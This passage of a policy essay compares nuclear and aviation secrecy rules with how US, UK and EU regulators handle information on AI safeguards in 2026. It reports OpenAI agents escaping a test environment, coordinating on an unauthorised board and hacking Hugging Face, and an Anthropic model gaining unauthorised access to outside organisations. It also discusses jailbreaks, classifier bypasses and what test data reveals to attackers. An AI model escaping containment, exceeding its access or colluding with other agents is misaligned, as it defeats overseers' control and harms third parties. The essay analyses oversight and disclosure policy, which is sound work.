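California's rule requires the most public explanation from the company, which must describe the character of what it removed and justify removing it. But no official has to approve the redaction beforehand, and none routinely reads the missing passage. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation and could presumably demand the full text in an investigation. But the office would need some reason for suspicion to open one, and a carefully redacted document may not provide any.

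Suppose a company discovers that its classifier misses most dangerous requests in one language. It publishes its overall success rate but removes a paragraph "to protect public safety". That is a good reason if the paragraph only names the language, but a much worse one if it also reveals that the company has known about the gap for five months and done nothing. Readers of the published version can't tell which is the case. At a nuclear plant, an NRC inspector could read the removed paragraph and ask about the delay.

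New York's original rule came closer to this. State officials could ask for the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to model it on California's law, so the rule due to take effect in January 2027 is probably closer to California's.

Companies that sign the European code send the AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each model the code covers. They publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself. The European arrangement is the closest of the three to the nuclear one, in which the regulator sees the whole security plan and the public sees very little.

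All three sets of AI rules let companies protect trade secrets or other commercial information, as the aviation SSI rules do. But TSA officials decide what counts as a trade secret under the SSI rules, while the company's own staff decide under the AI rules.

California also exempts some of what it receives from its public records law, including the reports of serious safety incidents that companies must send to its Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It would not protect an employee who called a reporter, as MacLean did.

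### Testers who come by invitation

CAISI is the closest thing to a federal inspector. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let CAISI's staff test models before release, but because they are voluntary, CAISI can't compel a company to fix what it finds.

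Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute defines CAISI's responsibilities and that more money might not give it the authority to carry them out. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's official page for the center describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. The NRC also talks to the companies it oversees, but it can fine them.

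CAISI's work has also become harder for outsiders to see. In June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. The pause may have been meant to be temporary, but in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny unit that had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Its head, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

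PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An inspector who answers to politicians may find it hard to announce that a favoured company's safeguards failed, or that a disfavoured company's held. The NRC can also face political pressure. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason. But a statute requires the NRC to test each plant, and a President can't cancel that duty by telling its staff to stop.

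Private evaluators have sometimes done better at informing the public. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26 explaining why its safeguards had failed. The two organisations published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

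This is good evidence that a company can reveal a great deal about a failed safeguard within weeks without being legally required to. It is weaker evidence about failures in general, because OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet after another company had been hacked, and OpenAI had invited the investigators.

### Rules that only the participants could read

The executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI models before release. A developer would first work with the government to decide whether a model was covered. If it was, the government would get access for up to 30 days before anyone else, and selected "trusted partners" could also have the model early. Forlini (2026) notes in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the order expressly states it does not create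 a mandatory licensing or permit requirement.

But ten days after the order, the government used export controls against Fable 5, so a company had reason to wonder how voluntary a government request would be.

The order classified both the benchmarks for measuring a model's hacking ability and the threshold at which the framework would cover a model. It didn't classify the framework itself, and many observers expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that the framework was finished and that the White House wouldn't reveal its contents. An official explained that leaving things unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

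The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that nothing in the order required the government to publish them. Some information got out anyway. A day after the meeting, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the planned exemption for lower-cost open models.

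The objections came from left and right. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, accepted that some details might need protection but argued for narrow restrictions. It saw no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. More than two dozen organisations then signed a letter asking for the release of the whole framework. Gold (2026) first reported the letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

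Part of the complaint was about competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up might therefore build a model without knowing how the government would review it, while its largest rivals had already commented on a draft. CBS News found that the framework had still not been published on September 10.

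The nuclear and aviation regimes keep some information secret but publish the rules that govern the secrecy. Anyone can read Part 73 and find out that alarm layouts are secret, who may see them and what the penalties are. The NRC even publishes a general description of the attackers a plant has to withstand, and protects only the details. The executive order seemed to propose something similar for AI, with secret benchmarks inside a framework that could be public. But the White House withheld the framework too, and in the older regimes that is the part that lets outsiders judge whether officials are using their powers properly.

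### Twelve weeks to a refusal

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, asked four agencies for the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued them on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the organisation's reasons. Protect Democracy accepts that the government should test advanced models rigorously, but objects that officials may be choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without legislation or outside oversight. It also accuses the Trump administration of using regulatory power to reward and punish companies.

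The complaint describes how secrecy disables each of the usual checks. Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and courts can't review decisions they can't identify. Companies outside the programme can't find out why they were excluded. Independent evaluators studying the Hugging Face attack couldn't tell whether the government's review would test for the same failure.

Protect Democracy also argued that the information would soon be out of date, because each new model brought another round of hidden decisions. The argument against the comparison uses the same point, its second premise, for the opposite purpose. If AI information loses its value within weeks, a government can avoid scrutiny by delaying its release, even if it eventually loses in court.

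The first 132 pages came quickly, by mid-September, but almost everything was blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. They revealed little more than the names of two senior officials involved in the discussions. The two sides then reached an agreement about producing records. The government declined to hand over the key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

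On October 30, twelve weeks after the request, the government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, on the White House's AI pre-release review framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and the attached index, which describes each record without revealing its contents.

| Records | Exemptions claimed | What they cover |
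|---|---|---|
| The framework, 7 pages, dated July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 | National security, another statute, and internal deliberations or legal advice |
| A draft executive order, 7 pages, dated May 24 | 5 | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners, 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 | National security, another statute, and confidential business information |

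The government has a plausible case for the last group. It said it had derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. Thieves could also use a public list to learn which organisations held a powerful model before its release, and some of those organisations may be easier to break into than the developer. The framework may contain similarly sensitive details, since the order called for it to cover cybersecurity and the risk from insiders while the government has access to a model.

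The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. Exemption 1 applies only to properly classified information, and in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request, under strict conditions. The letter warned of "grave damage to national security", language close to the test for Top Secret. If the seven pages could do that much harm, it is hard to see why officials had not classified them before going through them at a meeting with a group of companies.

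The request also asked what legal authority the framework rested on. The government cited the draft executive order, which it withheld. A regulator doesn't normally need to hide the law it is acting under. Section 147, by contrast, is a public statute.

For Exemption 3, the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to share information about computer threats and shields some of what they share from FOIA. Its protections lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods, so they are an unreliable basis for any lasting regime. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

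### Secrecy first, or inspectors first?

One argument for a statute like the nuclear one is that the people who now decide what to keep secret about AI safeguards have the most to gain from secrecy. Companies redact their own reports, and the White House withholds its own rules. Section 147 would give both less freedom to do this, because it has a harm test and makes the NRC answer to Congress and the courts. Under a similar law, a company would also have to show the regulator any passage it redacted.

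A statute might also get testers more information. Companies may hesitate to hand over a list of unfixed weaknesses if they fear that an agency will leak it or have to release it.

The government can already withhold much of what companies volunteer, which weakens the argument about release under FOIA. The leading case is about nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and keeps its reports confidential. The institute shared some reports with the NRC on condition that the agency didn't publish them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the agency could refuse to release them, because companies had provided the information voluntarily and didn't normally make it public. A company that lets CAISI see its classifier tests today could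 make much the same argument. A new statute would add more to the duties of the people who hold the information than to FOIA's exemptions.

The opposing view is that a secrecy law for AI would come before any agency was equipped to check what it hid. The nuclear and aviation precedents support this view. The NRC had been licensing and inspecting plants for about five years before Congress enacted section 147, and its predecessor had done so for much longer. The Federal Aviation Administration was regulating airlines well before the 1974 law that led to the SSI rules. In both cases, Congress restricted public access when an agency could already examine the withheld information. A similar law for AI in 2026 would leave that job to a small centre without a permanent leader, a statutory mandate or, it seems, permission to publish.

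Self-regulation might not fill the gap. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that a new White House task force, set up alongside six leading AI developers, may let the industry create its own body for safety and security standards. The nuclear industry's institute is an encouraging precedent, and its inspectors can probably be franker because their reports stay private. But the NRC, a public regulator, can also inspect the same plants. An AI version would keep its reports private without a public regulator to inspect the same companies.

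TSA's record also suggests that official control does not ensure secrecy is used honestly. The agency had a statute, a regulation, a dedicated office and outside auditors, yet its officials still marked embarrassing material as SSI. But people outside TSA found out. GAO examined the designations, House staff questioned the officials who made them, and Roth could read the passages he thought TSA was wrong to hide. No comparable outsider has a right to read what an American AI company removes from its safety report, unless a prosecutor opens an investigation.

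The domestic half of the third premise is therefore true of the United States today, but not because AI companies are privately owned. Congress could require inspections of AI safeguards, as it did for nuclear security, and the EU has already given its regulator access to the full reports of companies that sign its code. If Congress passed new secrecy rules before requiring inspections, the rules would mostly protect the companies. Requiring inspections first would be useful even without new secrecy rules, because existing exemptions already cover much of what inspectors would collect.

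## National secrecy rules and firms that work across borders

Congress could give an American agency the power to inspect AI companies, but it could not give that agency power over the British and European officials who want to see the same companies' safeguards. Under the third premise, this is another reason a national secrecy rule would fail.

Like AI, nuclear power and aviation have no single world regulator. An airline that flies from Frankfurt to Chicago answers to at least two governments, and both need to know something about how it protects the flight.

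### How nuclear and aviation secrets cross borders

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material opened for signature in 1980, the year Congress enacted section 147. It originally dealt mainly with nuclear material in international transport, which several governments may have to guard in turn. A state that receives information in confidence under the Convention must take appropriate measures, consistent with its own law, to protect it. If states pass such information to an international organisation, they must take steps to keep it confidential there too.

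The same article lets a state withhold information if its own law forbids sharing it, or if sharing it would endanger the state's security or the protection of nuclear material. The Convention therefore protects what states choose to share and leaves their own secrecy rules in place. An amendment in force since 2016 added the principle that each state should have its own rules to protect information that could compromise physical protection.

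The International Atomic Energy Agency advises states on what those rules might cover. Its guidance, *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information*, gives transport details and information about an organisation's staff as examples of what may be sensitive. The agency warns that adversaries with easy access to poorly secured information can plan an attack "with relatively little effort or risk". This concern about attackers' effort applies even to information they could eventually find out some other way.

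The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets security standards in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil flight. Member states must protect aviation security information, including what other states share with them. ICAO has no inspectors who can fine an airline, and a state that can't meet a standard may notify ICAO of the difference.

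The United States also applies its own rule directly to foreign companies. *49 C.F.R. Part 1546* requires foreign airlines with a TSA-mandated security programme to limit SSI to people who need to know it, and to refer requests from anyone else to TSA. Another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *TSA inspection authority* (2014), lets TSA inspect a foreign airline "at any time or place" and copy its records to check that it complies. In practice, an inspection abroad presumably needs the host government's cooperation.

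A German airline accepts these duties so that it can fly to Chicago. If German police asked to read its American security programme, the airline would have to refer them to TSA, and the two governments could then settle the matter. A German court might be less willing to accept such a referral.

AI has no treaty of this kind, but the European Union has a law that can compel access to safeguards. In 2026, the American government showed how it could use export controls.

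### Fable 5, from June 9 to July 1

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

Amazon's researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 look for software vulnerabilities. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had a business interest in Fable 5 as well as some knowledge of its risks. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to an unnamed source cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Amazon did not immediately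 comment.

The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Its ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had also reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. It said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

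The government put more weight on how Anthropic had behaved. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an unnamed senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust in it. Both accounts could be true, because a company can respond badly to a minor problem. But the public had to weigh an anonymous official's judgement against the description of a company with a stake in the matter.

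In Anthropic's later tests, the models that reproduced the exploit demonstration included its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those results are right, the order withheld from foreigners a capability that a Chinese model already had.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that on June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said that the new classifier blocked nearly every use of the Amazon technique but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The public learned the opinion of CAISI's federal testers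 from Anthropic, the company they had tested, which said they agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the models no longer needed an export licence, and Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to new jailbreaks, so that officials can test them.

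### A control on access, not on information

As Anthropic described it, the June order limited who could use two models. It did not make the Amazon technique secret or stop anyone from discussing it.

Anthropic discussed the weakness publicly on the evening the order arrived, when it was still unfixed. Under a rule modelled on the one for Safeguards Information (SGI), even that short description might have been illegal, yet it was the company's main evidence that the government had overreacted. Under such a rule, the official could still have accused Anthropic of recklessness, but the company could not have publicly explained the dispute. It could have gone to court, since section 147 allows judicial review, but a closed hearing would have done little to inform its customers. The description probably did little harm, because it was vague and Anthropic was already switching the model off.

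The episode gives the first premise some support. People outside Anthropic had found a way past a new safeguard by the third day after launch, apparently without a leak. But Amazon, which found it, is not an ordinary outsider, and if weaker models could do the same work, its technique was hardly worth protecting. A universal jailbreak would have been worth protecting, but nobody was known to have found one. The events of June 2026 therefore provide no evidence about how long a serious weakness would stay secret.

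The second premise is weaker. Anthropic closed the weakness within 18 days of the order, but the government had acted only three days after the launch, so officials can act while the information is still current. They may have acted this quickly partly because they did not write down their reasons. A lawful designation would probably take longer, unless the rule listed the protected categories in advance, as the nuclear and aviation rules do.

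As for the third premise, the US government cut off a model's users around the world in one evening. Having foreign customers evidently doesn't put an American AI company beyond the government's power. But the order was imprecise, since it was aimed at foreigners and also shut out Americans.

The order puzzled some supporters of export controls on AI. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out" and banned even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. American export law generally treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if both people are in the same California office. This probably explains why the order covered staff.

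A secrecy rule could base access on a person's job rather than nationality. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but far fewer need to know where a classifier fails, and the company already knows who they are. Under the need-to-know test, a Canadian engineer who repairs the classifier could qualify. If Congress instead copied the nationality test from the June order, it could deny access to some of the people who fix the weaknesses.

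### Britain waits its turn

UK AISI tested Fable 5 before its launch in June. In September, the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic made available only to a set of American organisations.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico broke the story on September 24 and a British official confirmed it the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the story appeared. According to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

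A senior American official said that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's work on Fable 5, unless American testers had tested that model first too.

The United States has a reasonable case for going first. A model that can find unknown flaws in software may find them in American banks and power grids, and every extra organisation that holds it before release is another place it could leak from. A head start of a few days would do Britain little harm. The harm is greater if the head start lasts until the launch, because British testers can then no longer help fix jailbreaks before the public gets access. Once a model is on general sale, the institute can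 at least use it through an ordinary account, but it couldn't do that with Mythos 5.1.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic faced no legal conflict in September, because Britain had no right to test their models. Leading developers had voluntarily given the British institute access since its creation in 2023, and they could stop when the American government asked. That government needed no secrecy statute to control what a close ally learned about AI safeguards. The allies had no public rules either, so reporters had to find out that the institute was waiting in a queue, just as they had to piece together the unpublished American testing framework.

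### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission is in a stronger position than the British institute because it can demand answers. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for the most capable models, has had this power since August 2, 2026. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said beforehand that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory then.

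The first serious use of these powers followed two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

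On October 9, Virkkunen described the requests to the Commission's panel of independent scientific experts without naming the companies. The requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The question about containment is not strictly about AI safeguards as defined here, because it concerns confining a model rather than stopping people from misusing it. The questions about evaluation and monitoring could easily lead companies to disclose test results and monitoring methods, which are among the most sensitive information about AI safeguards.

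Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that people familiar with the case had told Bloomberg the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk. On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

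The European Commission has broad powers to examine AI models itself. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, lets it ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make it work) and the infrastructure that runs it. Evaluators can get every kind of access that the company's own employees have, and more. The company may not impose technical or other restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can make the company turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Most of these powers are similar to those of an NRC inspector at a nuclear plant.

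The act also has rules for keeping what the Commission learns confidential. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider whether that person has proper information security, and the expert must promise to protect sensitive material. Members of the scientific panel have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

In a formal proceeding, the Commission can require a company to mark the passages it considers confidential, justify each claim and supply a redacted version with a short description of everything it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may assume that nothing in the document is confidential. The Commission may also publish a passage if the public interest in publishing it outweighs the company's interest in keeping it confidential, but it must first give the company a week to object.

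If the Commission's file on one developer contained a rival's test results, the developer's own staff could not read the unredacted version. Outside lawyers and technical experts the developer had named in advance could usually read it if they accepted the Commission's terms. American courts take a similar approach when they let a party's lawyers see sensitive security information (SSI) in a civil case.

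These European rules are closer to a protected-information regime than anything American law has for AI, but they protect only information that reaches the Commission, and are mostly meant to protect business secrets. They would not stop an employee in San Francisco from posting an unfixed jailbreak online.

### One weakness, two governments

American officials want some of the same information. On October 9, the day Virkkunen addressed the panel, President Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Two governments can receive the same report, but a conflict arises if one forbids a disclosure that the other requires.

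Suppose Congress has passed a law for AI modelled on the one for SGI. A company in California discovers that its classifier misses most of the dangerous requests hidden in one type of file. Because the weakness is unfixed, the law makes it secret, and only authorised people may learn of it. The following week, the Commission opens an evaluation and asks for the classifier's test results within 21 days.

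If the company refuses, it risks a fine of 3% of its yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. If it complies, the engineer who sends the file may have committed a felony under the American law. Most companies would probably follow the American law, because they would rather pay a fine than let an employee go to prison.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice addresses this problem with an exception for national security law, but the article on access in the Commission's implementing act has no such exception. An American secrecy rule might even count as one of the restrictions the act forbids, though the Commission has not yet tested this.

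The company could ask an American agency for permission to disclose the information, as a foreign airline refers requests for Sensitive Security Information (SSI) to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). This would take the decision away from the company, which would otherwise be tempted to cite American law to avoid embarrassing questions from Europe. But the agency's answer would be useful only if it came before the engineers replaced the classifier.

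The company could also let European evaluators read the results in a locked room at its office and take nothing away. This makes a leak less likely but doesn't remove the legal conflict, because an unauthorised person who reads a secret has learned it, even without taking a copy.

Congress could avoid the conflict by writing the law to authorise disclosure to foreign regulators that protect information to an agreed standard, while letting an American agency object in particular cases. The company could then answer the Commission without breaking either law. Adding such a provision would be much harder after the first fine, when each government would be defending its own authority.

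Airlines have already faced a similar conflict of laws. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States demanded access to the booking records of passengers flying there, while European data protection law restricted what airlines could send. The EU and the United States reached an agreement in 2004, but the European Court of Justice annulled it in 2006, and a lasting replacement took until 2012, though flights continued in the meantime. It is encouraging for AI companies that governments found a way for firms to obey both sides, but this took about a decade, and Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months.

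### What allies already share

A defender of the comparison can reply that governments already share secrets much more dangerous than a jailbreak. Britain and the United States have exchanged intercepted communications under a 1946 agreement, and a 1958 agreement lets them exchange information about the design of nuclear weapons. The United States and the EU have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007. The defender can argue that allies who trust one another with warhead designs would surely be able to share a classifier's test results.

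This reply refutes the claim that secrecy can't work across borders, but it gives less reason to think existing agreements would carry over to AI. Those agreements cover secrets that one government holds and chooses to share with another. British scientists who receive American warhead data, for example, can't fine the laboratory that produced it. AI safeguard information belongs to companies, and the official asking for it may want to use it against them.

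A treaty that copied the confidentiality article of the nuclear Convention would therefore not solve the hardest case, because it would oblige the Commission to protect whatever the United States let it see, but the United States could still forbid the disclosure. To help the company in California, an agreement would also have to limit when each side could forbid disclosure to the other's regulators. The United States might accept such limits more readily for Britain than for the EU, because the British institute only tests models, while the Commission can take them off the market.

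The September dispute is an argument for putting such an agreement in writing. Britain's access to new models depended on goodwill. Britain lost that access and regained it within weeks, and nobody publicly explained the reversal. Under a written agreement, American agencies might still have received the models first, but the British would have known how long they had to wait.

An agreement among allies would not bind a Chinese developer. An American company could obey every secrecy rule about a jailbreak while a student in another country found the same jailbreak on a Chinese open-weight model and published it.

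## Which AI safeguard information could be protected, and how

A secrecy rule for AI could cover only some of what a company knows about its safeguards, as the nuclear rules do for plants. Those rules protect a plant's alarm layout but not a camera that anyone can see from the road.

Information about AI safeguards is a good candidate for secrecy if outsiders would struggle to find it by testing the model, it stays true long enough to be worth guarding, and it is much more useful to attackers than to anyone else, including customers, researchers and other developers.

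The answers below are judgements about a hosted model with good safeguards, since secrecy does little to protect a badly defended one. The table separates thresholds from training data, and failure rates from detailed results, because they need different treatment. It also adds weaknesses that several developers share.

| Information | Can outsiders find it by testing? | How long does it stay true? | Help to an attacker | Loss to others if hidden | Treatment |
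|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall design | Partly, and companies publish much of it | A year or more | Small | Large | Publish |
| Classifier thresholds | Roughly | One to three months | Moderate | Small | Protect while in use |
| Classifier training data | Hardly at all | Months, but decades for accurate weapons content | Large | Moderate | Protect, but let evaluators see it |
| Overall failure rates | Yes, at some expense | Until the next classifier | Small | Large | Publish |
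| Detailed test results | Only for their own attempts | Months | Large | Moderate | Protect, and publish a summary |
| Unfixed weaknesses | With a lot of work | Days to months | Large | Moderate, and more if the company delays | Protect until a deadline |
| Fixed weaknesses | With a lot of work | Out of date here, perhaps not elsewhere | Small, unless other models share them | Large | Publish after a short delay |
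| Weaknesses that developers share | More easily, because any affected model will do | Until the slowest developer fixes them | Large | Large for developers who haven't heard | Tell the developers, then protect until a deadline |
| Monitoring methods | Hardly at all | Possibly years | Large | Moderate | Protect the triggers, publish what the company keeps about users |

### Weaknesses that still work

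The case for secrecy is strongest for a universal jailbreak that engineers are working to fix, and much weaker if nobody is working on a fix. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, now a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, the developer of Grok. The email included evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply, according to a later article by Gleave and Barton-Cooper.

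They suggest that one reason for such silence is that documenting a risk creates a record that victims could later use against the company in court. If a rule kept jailbreaks secret until the company fixed them, a company could keep a researcher quiet indefinitely by not fixing them.

A deadline would prevent this. Security researchers traditionally kept a software flaw quiet for a few months while its owner repaired it, and then published. For AI, the period should start when the company receives the report. 90 days would probably be enough in most cases, going by Anthropic's own estimates of how long repairs take. An outside reviewer could allow more time before the working prompt is published, but the company would not need to hide that a weakness exists. Timm and colleagues named the two models that failed their tests and published shortened transcripts, but sent the full versions only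 to the affected companies.

### Training data and monitoring

A classifier's training data may include attack prompts that testers have found and examples of the answers it should block. Users can't recover this data, and an attacker would find it useful. But if the company hides it, outsiders can't notice gaps, such as a language with hardly any examples. Publishing the number of examples in each language would also show attackers which language to try, so this information is better shared with evaluators who have promised to keep it confidential.

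Competitors may need the data as well. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want AI companies to share datasets that would strengthen their safeguards, much as companies share crash data from autonomous vehicles. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want members to publish how much they use the agreement.

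Monitoring methods are easier to hide, as Swire's camera example suggests, but monitoring also affects people who have done nothing wrong. If a company bans a user by mistake, the user can't easily appeal without knowing what caused the ban. Users also have reason to know how long the company keeps their conversations and whether staff read them. A company can disclose both without revealing which patterns lead to a review.

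### Failure rates

TSA treats the performance data of airport scanners as SSI. AI rules shouldn't protect overall failure rates in the same way. An attacker could use these rates to choose which model to try first, and Timm and colleagues worry that terrorists whom one model refuses could look for another. But an attacker could discover the weakness of either of the two worst models in their test for less than $300. Customers and legislators are unlikely to run such tests, and they can't press a company to improve a safeguard if they don't know that it fails.

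More detailed figures are riskier to publish. Suppose a classifier blocks 99.5% of dangerous requests in most languages but only 70% in one, which makes up 5% of the test. Its overall rate is 0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 70%, or about 98%. Publishing only the overall rate hides the gap from attackers, but also from everyone else. The company could publish the overall rate immediately, give the breakdown by language to evaluators and regulators, and publish it after improving the classifier.

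Benchmarks already combine public results with secret tests. The consortium MLCommons maintains a set of more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, some public for practice and the rest private for the official test. Its jailbreak benchmark compares a system's responses to dangerous prompts before and after testers rewrite them with known jailbreak techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes the methods and findings in enough detail for scientific scrutiny, but is written to limit how much it helps attackers.

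### Weaknesses that developers share

If a jailbreak works on three companies' models, keeping it secret at one company leaves the other two exposed. Contracts can make this worse, because researchers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks can't be sure they are allowed to warn other affected developers. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 doesn't pay researchers, but it also doesn't require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell other affected companies, and can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

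Ordinary software has had a clearinghouse for shared flaws since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center takes reports, contacts the affected companies and helps arrange publication after a fix. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, though developers can still ignore the reports.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, would give the government a larger role. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and authorise public disclosure. That would give the decision to people who can check how serious the problem is. But the NSA also collects foreign intelligence, so it might have its own uses for an unfixed weakness.

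The response needs a deadline, whoever coordinates it. Without one, everyone else has to stay quiet until the slowest developer has fixed its model, and the developer of an open-weight model can never fix the copies people have already downloaded.

### A list of nuclear warning signs

Some AI safeguard information comes from the nuclear weapons establishment. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began working with Anthropic to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone develop nuclear weapons. After a year of testing, the agency gave the company a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

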